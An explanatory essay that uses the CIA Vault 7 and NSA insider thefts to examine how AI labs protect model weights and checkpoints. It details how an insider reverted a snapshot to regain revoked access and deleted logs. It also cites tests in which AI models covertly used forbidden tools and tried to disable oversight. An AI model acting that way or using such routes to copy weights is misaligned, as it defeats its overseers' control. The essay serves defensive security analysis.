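# What the CIA and NSA hacking-tool thefts teach about securing AI research clusters and model checkpoints

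## What was stolen from the CIA and NSA, and what does an AI laboratory have to protect?

Between the 1990s and 2016, three people with security clearances took secret material from American intelligence agencies. Joshua Schulte copied the archive of hacking tools at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the programs the agency uses to break into other people's computers, and sent it to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. Harold Martin and Nghia Pho took material home from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and runs its own hacking operations. All three worked for the agencies as employees or contractors and had been given access because their work required it.

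Companies that develop AI models have to guard files too. Their most expensive work produces model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weight files and suitable computers can run the model. A thief can copy these files, as Schulte copied the tools, and leave the originals in place. Researchers also need to work with the weights every day. How much these companies can learn from the agencies' losses depends on whether the faults that let Schulte, Martin and Pho take secrets also exist where the companies train and store their models.

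### The three cases

Schulte wrote software from 2012 to 2016 for the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that conducts hacking operations, and for a while also administered one of the servers its developers used to build their tools. The developers worked on their own network, DevLAN. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he used a hidden administrator session on 20 April 2016 to copy the Center's tool-development archives from the backups. The CIA learned of the loss on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material under the name Vault 7; by November it had published 26 batches. In March 2020 a jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and false statements but could not agree on the espionage and hacking charges, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A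 second jury convicted him on those charges in July 2022. The judge later threw out one obstruction count and upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). In September 2023 a third jury found him guilty of child pornography offences over files the FBI had found on his home computer. On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years for all these offences together, so the sentence does not show what he would have received for the leak alone. Schulte was still appealing in July 2025, when Inner City Press reported that Furman had refused to suspend a forfeiture order during the appeal.

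Harold Martin was a contractor who worked for at least seven private companies between December 1993 and August 2016 and was assigned to a series of government agencies, including the NSA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he admitted that he had been stealing classified documents since the late 1990s and keeping them in his house and car. The FBI found them when it searched the house in August 2016. WSHU's *Ex-NSA Contractor Accused Of Taking Classified Information Is Indicted* (2017) put the total at six bankers boxes of paper and 50,000 gigabytes of electronic material. It is less clear how much of this consisted of hacking tools. Fortune (2017) relayed a claim by unnamed officials that Martin had taken more than 75 percent of the tools belonging to the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations,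 but prosecutors never charged him with that. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Harold T. Martin III* (2017), they listed twenty documents: thirteen from the NSA, five from U.S. Cyber Command, and one each from the CIA and the agency that runs spy satellites. These are briefings, reports, emails and similar documents, and the closest any comes to a hacking tool is a user's guide to one. Martin pleaded guilty to a single count, and Judge Richard Bennett sentenced him to nine years in July 2019. DW reported that Bennett acknowledged there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass anything on.

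Investigators searched Martin's house two weeks after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA hacking tools online, and for a time he looked like the obvious source. When he was sentenced, the authorities had still not publicly tied him or anyone else to the group.

Nghia Pho worked as a developer in the NSA's Tailored Access Operations from April 2006. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* says that between 2010 and March 2015 he took home Top Secret material, both paper and digital, and kept it in several places around his house in Maryland. Prosecutors did not say when the NSA found out. He pleaded guilty on 1 December 2017, and on 25 September 2018 The Washington Times (2018) reported that he had been sentenced to 66 months in prison. The court record does not cover what happened to the material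 in the meantime, but Krebs on Security (2017) cited press accounts that American intelligence officials believed hackers working for the Russian government had stolen it from Pho's home computer. The Justice Department's announcements do not mention this, though they quote the U.S. Attorney for Maryland, Robert Hur, as saying that Pho had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives at great cost. The NSA might have had to do so whether or not the material was stolen from Pho, because an agency often has to treat material as compromised once it has left the building.

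On the public record, only Schulte's case is a proven theft of hacking tools in bulk. Martin's and Pho's cases are also relevant because both men took secret material out of the same kind of organisation over many years, and because one of them worked in the unit that made the NSA's tools.

### How much the CIA lost

On 17 October 2017, seven months after the first Vault 7 publication, an internal CIA task force sent its findings to the agency's director and two other senior officials. Its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is the fullest public account of what was wrong with DevLAN, though most of the report has not been released. Senator Ron Wyden's website carries heavily redacted excerpts, with page numbers that jump from 14 to 45. The excerpts do not name Schulte, whom prosecutors had not yet charged with the theft when the report was written, and refer only to "a CIA employee"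 who stole the data in spring 2016.

The Task Force estimated that "at least 180 gigabytes to as much as 34 terabytes" of data was stolen. The upper figure is about 190 times the lower one.

The range is so wide because the investigators had no reliable record of what Schulte had copied. DevLAN had no user activity monitoring, which means recording what each user does on a system so that somebody can detect misuse, and its servers did not keep a robust audit record. Prosecutors later established that Schulte had also deleted hundreds of log files. The investigators knew what the network had contained and what WikiLeaks had published, which came from Stash, where the developers kept source code, and Confluence, where they kept shared documents. To estimate how much else he had taken, they made what they called "educated assumptions". Their explanation of how they arrived at either end of the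 range is redacted.

Even the later accounts differ slightly on what was taken. The Justice Department describes the theft of the Center's "entire" development archives. The Task Force judged that WikiLeaks held all of Stash and Confluence but, with moderate confidence, that it did not hold the folder with the final versions of the finished tools. Perhaps the two were only using "archives" differently. A year and a half after the theft, the CIA could not give a firm figure for how much had been stolen.

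### What an AI laboratory holds

An AI laboratory's equivalent of the tool archive is its model weights, which exist in many copies and change form several times on their way to the public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. The result is a very long list of numbers that is meaningless to a reader but holds the model's abilities.

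Companies differ and publish little about their internal arrangements, but an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters can illustrate the general pattern. It begins on a research cluster, the linked computers on which researchers train and test models. A researcher submits a job, scheduling software assigns it thousands of processors, and the job starts to read training data and adjust the weights. This first and most expensive stage is called pre-training. The training software spreads the weights across the memory of processors in many machines, because one processor could not hold them along with everything else that training needs. Engineers watch the run and restart it when something fails.

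Something usually does. A run can last for weeks or months on hardware that breaks regularly, so every so often the job writes out a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, often with the data needed to resume training. Checkpoints go to the checkpoint store, the file or object storage that the cluster's machines can reach. Here the weights become files, and files have a size:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

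A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at the common size of two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That is slightly more than the CIA's lowest estimate of the loss in Schulte's case. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, because widely used training methods keep three more four-byte numbers for every parameter, which adds 1.2 terabytes for this model. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need this extra data. A training run also leaves behind a series of checkpoints, and the later ones are nearly as good as the last.

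In post-training, other researchers then load a checkpoint and refine it, for example by rewarding the model for good answers. They try many variants, each with its own checkpoints. By this point, what outsiders think of as one model is many closely related files. Some are used daily, while others have not been opened since the experiment that produced them.

Testing brings in more people. Most testers only need to send the model questions and read its answers, which an interface can allow without giving them access to the model's files. Researchers who study the model's inner workings need to read the weights themselves. The difference between using a model and being able to read its weights matters a good deal for security, but it is hard to maintain in a research setting because the same person may need one kind of access one day and the other the next.

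For deployment, engineers often quantize the weights, which means storing each one in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. They then copy the weights to the servers that will answer customers. These servers may be in several data centres, and some may belong to a cloud company. Customers use only the interface, but every group of machines that serves the model has to hold a complete set of weights.

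By the end, researchers from several teams, the engineers who run the cluster, the people who manage storage and perhaps a cloud provider's staff have all handled the weights. So have many automated jobs, each running with somebody's permissions. Some of these people and programs are privileged users, meaning they are allowed to change a system's settings, accounts or logs. Schulte had been one on DevLAN. The laboratory's code and internal documents are also worth stealing. They hold its algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make its systems better, much as Stash and Confluence held the CIA's own methods and designs.

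Weights nonetheless get most of the attention. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives two of the reasons: weights are the end product of the whole investment, and many of a model's safeguards are in the weights or closely tied to them. The agenda recommends special hardware to guard weights, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but neither point is much disputed.

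### Has anyone stolen weights?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Laboratories therefore lack what would be the best guide to securing weights, a record of who stole them in the past, through which system, and with what access. Thefts may still have gone undetected, since the CIA didn't know about Schulte's theft for almost a year and then learned of it from WikiLeaks.

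One incident since then may count. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group known for going after money took billing information and access credentials. In the second, intruders got into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. On 24 October they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program on them, and they obtained datasets and what Greig calls "other AI-related data".

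Inc. Russia's summary of the statement Fireworks issued on 9 November lists model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, mentions partly built AI models, but places them in the first breach, not the second. Both accounts are second-hand and they disagree on the details, but together they make it fairly likely that intruders have now reached some company's model weights and that the company has admitted it. Fireworks mainly runs openly available models for other firms, so the weights were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download, not a leading developer's flagship model. The intruders were also outsiders, so we can learn little from the case about employees who already have access, who are the main concern of this comparison.

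The remaining option is to reason by analogy. The agencies lost closely guarded digital material to their own staff, and investigators worked out some of the reasons. Part of their findings is public. An AI laboratory resembles DevLAN in only some respects, so we have to identify which ones before applying those findings.

### When a lesson carries over

Drawing lessons from the CIA for AI companies requires examining what AI companies are like. Observing that they also employ clever people who dislike bureaucracy is not enough to justify telling them to fix everything that was wrong at the CIA. Those recommendations might be sensible, but they would not be lessons from the CIA.

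Under a stricter test, the lesson of a loss carries over only if there is evidence that its cause is also present in an AI laboratory. The Task Force found, for instance, that DevLAN's users shared administrator-level passwords. Advising laboratories against this does no harm, but calling DevLAN's history a warning to them requires evidence that they do it, or do something with the same effect. That evidence could be an incident report, a company's own security documents, or testimony from people who have worked there. Without it, outsiders do not know whether the fault is present, and they cannot conclude that it is absent. Some causes plainly do not carry over. Martin filled boxes with paper, which is not a practical way to take 100 billion numbers out of a laboratory.

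Because the test starts from the agencies' failures, it cannot reveal a danger that laboratories face but the agencies did not. For example, the Fireworks intruders got in through another company's cloud service, a route that Schulte, Martin and Pho did not use to take anything out.

The sample is also poor in ways that closer reading cannot fix. It consists of three people, all of whom were caught. Someone who copied the same files and quietly sold them to a foreign government might have behaved quite differently, and would not appear in any Justice Department announcement. Martin and Pho pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the evidence against them, and what the public knows of their conduct is largely what they and the prosecutors agreed to put in writing. The main source on DevLAN's faults is the CIA's own document, from which the agency removed most of the pages. Secret agencies also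 have a stronger hold over their staff, who have clearances and face prison for taking a document home, than an AI company has over its researchers.

The Task Force wrote that other CIA systems at the time also lacked user activity monitoring, and that many were as poorly secured as DevLAN. No theft from those systems has been publicly reported. Lax security, then, was not enough by itself to produce a theft; it also took an insider like Schulte, who had a grievance and an administrator's knowledge of the backups. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such a person turns up. The systems with no reported theft don't settle the question either, because the Task Force conceded that the CIA would not have noticed the loss of most of the data on them.

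## What goes wrong when developers run their own systems?

Schulte knew the backups well because he had helped maintain the servers. His team, the Operations Support Branch, built tools on short deadlines and also ran the server behind Stash and Confluence. Two former colleagues testified about this arrangement at his second trial, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022).

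Jeremy Weber, one of the developers, had also administered Stash and Confluence. He agreed that it was a thankless job on top of their real one, and that the developers had been trying to pass it to the CIA's infrastructure branch almost since they set the products up. They did the work because nobody else was doing it. When the branch took over in April 2016, it had nobody, as far as Weber knew, who was proficient in Linux, the operating system the servers ran on. Somebody present that weekend, possibly Weber himself, found a web page explaining how to reset the login keys.

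Administrator rights also spread for small, sensible reasons. Confluence pages lacked the classification markings that CIA staff were supposed to use, so Frank Stedman, the other colleague, became an administrator to add templates for them. The role also let him change other people's permissions.

This became a problem when Schulte moved to another branch and Weber removed his control over some shared code libraries. Schulte found out on 14 April 2016 and gave himself the rights back, because he was still an administrator of all of Stash. Stedman told the court that security on DevLAN, as on most networks, depended on trusting administrators to use their powers properly. Over the following weekend, the infrastructure branch took administrator powers away from all the developers, but it missed a key that Schulte had kept.

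At the trial Schulte, who was representing himself, suggested that anyone with the server's master key had authorisation to do whatever the key allowed. Weber disagreed, saying that being able to do something was different from being authorised to do it. On DevLAN, little besides good behaviour stopped people from exceeding their authorisation.

### A password page and its readers

The developers shared passwords too. The Register (2020) reported that the password for the Confluence machine was "123ABCdef" and that the password for "root", the default Linux account with full control of the system, was "mysweetsummer" on the main DevLAN server. Both were on the group's internal pages. *What is the root user?*, a post on emptywheel, a blog that followed the case closely, quotes Weber's testimony that many of the passwords there belonged to test machines and existed only because the software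 required one. Only members of the branch could open the page.

Some developers could see the problem. In January 2015 one wondered in a comment whether the security staff would have a heart attack if they saw the page, and another replied that only the branch could see it. Two months later Schulte emailed his colleagues that he had put the server's passwords on the page about it, which again only the branch could see.

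Weber denied that Schulte had ever complained to him that DevLAN was vulnerable to theft. He said he would have told Schulte to fix any such problem, because the two of them were responsible for those products. So a warning about the servers would have gone to the people who had set them up.

### Nobody's job

The CIA Task Force called such systems "shadow IT", meaning systems that a part of the agency builds and runs outside the central IT department. The investigators accepted that there was often a good reason for shadow IT, usually speed or a special mission need, but they objected that it let system owners decide "how or if they will police themselves".

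The CIA also had no single officer with the power to ensure that all its systems were built securely and stayed secure, so the Task Force concluded that no one was accountable. The agency held frequent security reviews and training for privileged users, but its definition of that group centered on people with special rights on the main office network. The reviews and training therefore left out privileged users on systems such as DevLAN, who included some of the staff who could do the most damage. The Task Force gave the tool developers as an example.

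Despite these problems, DevLAN was certified and accredited, and the Task Force agreed that it met every agency requirement in force at the time of the theft. Those requirements did not include the controls that DevLAN turned out to need. An AI company's certificates likewise show only that its systems met a standard, which may not require the controls those systems need.

### Whose login was it?

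Shared passwords also make it harder to work out who did something. A log entry typically records an account, a time and perhaps the machine the user connected from. If ten people use the same account, investigators can't tell from the account name which of them acted.

Schulte's defence used this at the first trial. emptywheel's *Steve Bellovin Weighs In on the Schulte Mistrial Request* (2020) quotes a declaration by the defence's technical expert, computer scientist Steve Bellovin, who argued that anyone with a working login to the Confluence machine could have reached the backups. Every member of the branch, including a friend of Schulte's known in court as Michael, could look up the password for the login "confluence". According to Bellovin, the password still worked after the clean-up of 16 April, so Michael could have used it on 20 April to access the same files.

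Prosecutors had argued that Michael couldn't have reached the backups because he wasn't an administrator of the Atlassian products, Stash and Confluence. Bellovin seems to have been right on this point, since Weber said in 2022 that he believed connecting to the backup folder didn't depend on those rights. But the prosecutors had a stronger argument. They said the underlying server's logs showed no other user logged in as root while somebody was rolling the Confluence machine back to an earlier state, which opened the way to the backups. They also called Bellovin's account of Michael's access incorrect, but saved their reasons for cross-examination. The Confluence machine's own logs of that activity no longer existed, and the prosecutors blamed Schulte for that as well.

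The evidence on Stash was weaker. emptywheel noted that the government had logs pointing to the copying of the Confluence backup but apparently none for Stash, and defence lawyers asked about missing Stash logs from mid-January to 21 April 2016. The government's expert instead compared the files on WikiLeaks with the CIA's and concluded that the Stash data dated from between 26 February and 4 March. The defence could also point out that the system administrator who had changed the permissions had put a copy of Stash on a hard drive and no longer knew where the drive was.

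By the second trial the prosecution had a broad case that didn't depend on the name of an account. According to the transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, prosecutor Michael Lockard said in his closing argument that Schulte had used the key he had secretly kept, and compared the digital traces he left to security camera footage. Where traces were missing, Lockard said, the evidence showed Schulte deleting them. Lockard also said that at home in the following weeks, Schulte had downloaded a program that WikiLeaks recommends to leakers, bought equipment for connecting large hard drives, and wiped his computers. Schulte replied, according to Courthouse News, that the government had produced no hard "forensic artifacts" proving he was the culprit, but the jury convicted him.

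I think the defence's argument fairly criticised DevLAN, even though it failed to clear Schulte. Federal investigators could search his home and reconstruct what he had bought and downloaded. A company trying to find out which employee copied a checkpoint has no such power, and would depend much more on its own logs.

### What the NSA did about its administrators

The NSA had already had to think about privileged users after Edward Snowden, a contractor with such access, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. It responded with 40 measures called "Secure the Net". The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined some of them. The report is dated 29 August, the same month the FBI searched Martin's house. Pho had kept taking material home until March 2015,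 well after Snowden's leak.

The auditors looked at seven of the measures. According to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), the NSA had fully or partly carried out four, including two-stage authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, and controls that require two people for access. It had also cut the number of system administrators and sorted their rights into tiers. But Government Executive (2017) reported that the agency had no strategy or detailed plan for the programme and did not consistently secure its server racks. Federal Times quoted the auditors' overall conclusion that the effort "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders.

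The auditors' most useful finding was that the NSA could not say how many privileged users it had. According to Motherboard, the agency "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from a number of people and made them reapply over the next three months, but could not tell the auditors how many privileged users it had before or afterwards. The Washington Free Beacon reported that officials said they had lost the "manually kept spreadsheet" that tracked them. Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler as saying that the records were no better for the people allowed to move data on removable media. The agency may well have reduced the number of people with dangerous access, but nobody could check without a starting figure.

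### Who administers a research cluster?

For AI laboratories, the equivalent question is who can change permissions on the cluster and the checkpoint store. Given how such systems generally work, one candidate is the infrastructure team, which usually has root access to the machines. Researchers mostly submit jobs as ordinary users, but some may have administrator rights on a development machine, or inside the isolated environment where their job runs, because they need to install and debug software. Service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, are also candidates. The scheduler needs one to start jobs across the cluster, and so does the software that writes checkpoints or copies a finished model to the servers that customers use.

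This describes the technology, not any particular company. AI companies have published little about who holds these rights, whether their researchers share administrator accounts, or whether the people who use the checkpoint store can also grant access to it. Research clusters resemble DevLAN in that specialists need them to be fast and flexible, and ordinary office IT departments are rarely equipped to run them. That is a reason to ask whether AI companies share passwords or police themselves as DevLAN's owners did, but no one has shown that they do.

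AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, also need accounts with permissions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. That number doesn't show what each agent could access. An agent that can change permissions on the checkpoint store is a much greater worry than one that can only edit one folder of code.

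In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat such agents as potential insiders. Under their definition, insider risk arises when somebody has authorised access and does harm, intentionally or not. An AI model can meet both conditions. In tests, models have covertly tried to use tools that were off limits and to disable their oversight mechanisms. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues concede that behaviour in tests built to provoke it may not carry over to ordinary use. Their memorandum covers government agencies and contractors, not AI laboratories.

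It notes that most existing insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI models at all. The CIA's reviews missed the tool developers for much the same reason. An AI company that reviews its privileged employees every quarter could make the same mistake if it leaves out its agents' accounts.

### Limiting what an administrator can do

Separation of duties means dividing powers so that nobody can both misuse a system and hide the misuse. For instance, the people who use checkpoints don't decide who has access to them, and the people who grant access can't alter the logs. Schulte had been both a user and an administrator of Stash, so he could overrule Weber's decision about his own rights.

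This approach can fail because computer systems have layers. A researcher may not have permission to open a checkpoint, but whoever administers the storage underneath can often read the file. Separation also needs enough competent people on both sides. When the CIA's infrastructure branch finally took over the servers, it had too few people who knew how to run them, and a team in that position tends to ask the old administrators for help.

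Short-lived credentials limit how long people can keep access they should have lost. A user logs in to a central service, which issues a digital pass that expires after, say, eight hours. Before issuing another, the service checks whether the user is still entitled to it. Had DevLAN worked like this, Schulte's old key would have been useless by 20 April, four days after the clean-up, provided that someone had updated the central list. The same would have applied to the credentials of "Rufus", who had briefly been due to work in system administration. Schulte used those too, according to emptywheel.

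However, an expiring pass does not stop someone who is still entitled to access. Prosecutors said the network activity that Schulte erased on 20 April covered about an hour and a half, well within the life of an eight-hour pass. A training run that lasts for weeks has to renew its pass without a human present, so some program must be able to renew it, and a thief who takes control of that program can renew it too.

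Two-party authorisation is meant to prevent theft by people who still have legitimate access. A researcher who wants to copy a checkpoint out of the protected store submits a request naming the file and its destination. The system holds the request until a second person approves it, checks that the two are different people, carries out exactly that action and records both names. An insider would have to recruit or deceive a colleague to steal the file this way.

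A two-person rule works only if there is no other way to copy the data. The CIA already had a kind of two-person rule. Weber testified that a second person would review supposedly unclassified material before somebody took it out of the building. But the rule only caught people who asked, and Schulte didn't. A laboratory has the same gap if its checkpoint tool requires two approvals but a storage administrator can copy the same file with one command. Shared passwords would also defeat the rule, because one person could log in as both parties.

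The second person also has to be able to refuse. Some weeks after the theft, Schulte asked the infrastructure branch for administrator rights over Brutal Kangaroo, a tool project he had once led, and a member of that branch asked for his branch chief's approval. Schulte got the rights back. Weber later found that the developer who was supposed to take over the project had lost access to it. A request for access to one's old project looks routine, and an approver can't see what the person will do with that access.

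Agents can make more requests than people can carefully review. If each of 30,000 agents made one request a day that needed human approval, and each approval took one minute, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Few companies would pay for that, and people who approve a request every minute all day will soon stop reading them. A laboratory could require human approval only for a few actions, such as copying weights or changing permissions, and bar agents from those actions. It could also have another AI model review requests, but that model would itself be a privileged user, because it could approve access.

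## How can backups and checkpoints escape the limits set on live data?

When an organization revokes someone's access, it changes the permissions on its live systems, but older copies may still have the previous permissions. On 16 April 2016, CIA administrators made such a copy of Confluence just before they removed the developers' privileges on it. According to prosecutors, Schulte used that copy four days later to get his privileges back.

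The detailed account of those days comes from Patrick Leedom, the government's computer-forensics expert, who testified in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in February 2020 and again at the second trial. Schulte disputed much of it.

### From 16 to 20 April

Confluence ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a physical computer called the host. The host's administrators can start, stop, save and restore the virtual machine without having an account on it. A saved state, called a snapshot, includes the passwords and keys that the machine accepted at the time.

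On 15 April Schulte opened an administrator session on the host with a digital key. Leedom found no record that this session closed. The next day the administrators changed the passwords on the host and on Confluence, and replaced all the login keys on Confluence with a single new one. They had first taken a snapshot of Confluence in case the changes broke something. But they overlooked Schulte's key on the host.

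On 18 April Schulte complained by email that his permissions on the servers seemed to have disappeared overnight. Leedom said that Schulte used the session from 15 April to read the host's logs that evening. At noon on 20 April, staff learned by email that Confluence would move to new hardware the following Monday. After the move, control of the old host would no longer give control of Confluence.

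Leedom reconstructed the rest of that day largely from log files on Schulte's workstation and from fragments of deleted ones:

| Time on 20 April | What Schulte did, according to Leedom |
|---|---|
| 5:29 p.m. | Saved Confluence's current state as a snapshot named "bkup" |
| 5:35 p.m. | Returned Confluence to the snapshot of 16 April |
| 5:42 to 5:43 p.m. | Opened the two files of a Confluence backup dated 3 March |
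| 5:55 to 6:58 p.m. | Deleted log files from the host and from Confluence's folder on it |
| 6:51 p.m. | Returned Confluence to "bkup" |
| 6:55 p.m. | Deleted "bkup" |
| 7:07 p.m. | Locked the vault where he worked |

The backups were on a separate file server, and Confluence had a standing connection to it so that a script could send over a new backup every morning. The administrators left this connection in place on 16 April, and it was still there on the 25th. Leedom said that only an administrator logged in to the Confluence machine could use it to open the backups. The old snapshot still accepted the old password and keys, so reverting the machine to it gave Schulte that access again.

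Reverting to "bkup" at 6:51 then restored Confluence to how everyone had left it that afternoon. It also erased whatever the machine had recorded in the previous 76 minutes, because nobody had saved its state before reverting.

### Why a backup was worth taking

Leedom considered two other ways of taking all of Confluence. Someone could have saved its thousands of pages one by one or with a script, but would have needed administrator rights to see them all because some were restricted to certain users. Someone could also have exported the whole virtual machine, but it was about 200 gigabytes and had to be switched off first. The backup was only about 3 gigabytes, and anyone who could open its two files could read every page, including the restricted ones.

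The pages WikiLeaks published also appeared to come from a backup. An error stopped the backup script about three-quarters of the way through the database, before it reached the tables that matched users' names to their long internal identification numbers. Confluence never displayed these numbers to its users, but some of the pages on WikiLeaks showed them in place of names. WikiLeaks also published a page that a developer had created on 15 September 2015 and deleted the next day. Visitors to the live site could no longer see it, but it was still in the database, so the script copied it into the March backup.

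### What the defence disputed

At the second trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Schulte himself cross-examined Leedom, starting with who could reach the backups. Leedom agreed that if the backup folder had been open to many people on DevLAN, nobody would have needed to restore an old snapshot to reach them. But he had no document showing the folder's access rules in 2016. The investigators had arrived a year later, and the file server kept no history of its settings. Leedom inferred that the rules were strict from what the administrators told him and from a log entry showing that the file server had refused Schulte's attempt to connect the host to the backups. Schulte suggested that the server might have been set to refuse only the part of the network that his branch used.

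He then asked how the data had left. Leedom had found no copy command, no login to Confluence during the 76 minutes, and no removable drive connected to Schulte's workstation in that time. In 2020 Leedom had pointed to a SanDisk drive that Schulte connected at 5:19 p.m., shortly before the first snapshot, and erased the next morning. But the same log listed a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a drive but not write to it. If Schulte had connected the drive through the blocker, he couldn't have copied anything onto it. Leedom thought Schulte had made the copy from the Confluence machine, possibly to somewhere else on the network, and that the evidence had disappeared when Schulte restored "bkup".

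Schulte also argued that a thief could have taken the same material from a later backup, since each backup contained most of what came before. Leedom accepted this in general, but said it was harder to recover an old version of Confluence than of Stash. The CIA also kept backups at another site. Leedom had never been there, but had reviewed the data from it and found no sign that anyone had copied the files. Another possible route was a server that connected DevLAN to the network of the people who used the hacking tools. It stored backups in the same place, and Leedom had none of its logs.

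Leedom's strongest evidence was the timing. Of all the Confluence backups he checked, only the one from 3 March had an access time that differed from its creation time, and that access came seven minutes after the machine was restored to its earlier state. Schulte wanted to show the jury a short program he had written that could change a file's recorded times, and Judge Furman put off deciding whether to allow it. An access time also can't show that someone copied a file rather than just opened it.

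Which side was right about the route matters little to a company protecting its own copies, because Schulte's alternatives also involved saved copies with weak protection. Some of that weakness was real. Everyone on the network had full control of DevLAN's home folders, where people kept their own files, and Leedom believed that an administrator called Dave had a copy of Stash in his. According to emptywheel, Dave also couldn't remember whether he had wiped Stash from the hard drive he later lost.

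### Old permissions and control of the host

If Leedom was right, two general faults made the April sequence possible. The first was that a saved copy keeps the permissions that were in force when it was made. The administrators had changed the passwords on Confluence, but their snapshot was a working copy of the machine that still accepted the old ones. Taking the snapshot was good practice, because a mistake with the passwords could have shut everyone out. They could have deleted it once the new passwords worked, but it was still there four days later.

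Ordinary backup files also usually lose the access rules of the system they came from, so they are only as protected as the place where they are stored. The file server holding the Confluence backup checked only who was allowed to open the file, not the permissions Confluence enforced on each page.

The second fault was that someone who controls the host can override the limits set on its data. The administrators had removed Schulte's rights on Confluence, but he could still restore the entire machine to an earlier version. Anyone who can restore a storage volume, start a machine from an old image or read the disks underneath a file system can get around access limits in a similar way. A company reviewing who has access to a folder needs to count these people as well as those on the folder's own access list.

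Another weakness the CIA Task Force listed was that on DevLAN "historical data was available to users indefinitely". The published excerpts contain little more about it, but in practice it means that users could read more data every year without anyone deciding to extend their access. The Task Force also found that the CIA had not compartmented most of its sensitive tools, meaning that it had not limited each person to the material their work required. So someone who joined in 2015 to work on one tool could presumably look through work that others had finished long before. The exception was the folder of finished tools, which was on the same file server as the backups but had its own list of permitted users. Leedom testified that Schulte's account was not on that list, and the Task Force thought WikiLeaks probably didn't have the folder.

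### How training produces copies

DevLAN made its copies for convenience and safety, while developers save copies of a large model during training because the hardware keeps failing. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, roughly one every three hours.

Engineers therefore have to choose how often to save. Saving takes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval, assuming that training pauses while the checkpoint is written, is:

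interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Meta, the interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes. Over 54 days that would produce about 4,000 checkpoints, though Meta's actual schedule may have been quite different.

Checkpoints are too large for anyone to keep them all. A full checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters takes 14 terabytes, or 14 bytes per parameter. Two of those bytes store the weight itself. The other 12 store three four-byte numbers needed to resume training, which are a more precise master copy of the weight and two running averages used by the optimizer, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights.

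1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

Running the model requires only 2 of the 14 terabytes in each checkpoint. Keeping all 4,000 checkpoints would take 56,000 terabytes, so the software normally overwrites most of them and keeps the rest.

Researchers have good reasons to keep old checkpoints. A fault in the training data may only show up weeks later, when they need a checkpoint from before it began. They may also want to start several variants from the same point, or to study how an ability developed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia family to support that kind of study. Commercial developers don't usually say how many they keep.

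The checkpoint store then makes its own copies of each file on several machines, and perhaps in a second data centre, so that the file can survive a broken drive. Copies that a storage system manages itself usually follow that system's rules, so they add little risk of this kind. A copy that someone exports to a different system follows whatever rules apply there, which was the problem with the Stash copy in Dave's folder.

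Storage snapshots pose the risk closest to what happened on DevLAN. On many file systems, a snapshot preserves each file's permissions along with its contents, and ordinary users can browse old snapshots to recover files they deleted by mistake. If an administrator revokes a researcher's access to a checkpoint folder on Monday, the researcher may still be able to open it in last Friday's snapshot. Cloud object storage generally avoids this because it holds files under a central set of access rules, and a change to those rules can cover old versions as well as new ones.

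Deleting a file may not remove it either. In Amazon's S3 storage service, once a customer has switched on versioning, an ordinary delete command only adds a marker that hides the file. The earlier version stays until someone deletes that specific version or a rule removes it on a set date. This lets people recover files they deleted by mistake, but a list of visible files can leave out most of what a thief could recover.

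Quantized versions and the copies on serving machines add to the total. At four bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model shrinks from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. A researcher may put another copy of the weights in a work folder because it loads faster from there. Any of these copies is enough to run the model, though not to resume training properly.

There is good public evidence that training produces many copies and that at least some developers keep long series of them. Outsiders don't know whether AI companies leave old permissions on those copies or let people who administer the hosts restore them. By the test described at the start, the first half of the CIA's problem applies to AI companies, but whether the second half does is still a question for each company.

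### A hundred checkpoints

Suppose the company keeps a hundred full checkpoints of this model, which take up 1,400 terabytes. A thief needs only 2 terabytes of that to have a usable model. An insider only has to find one checkpoint that somebody forgot, so the company has to keep track of all hundred and protect each one.

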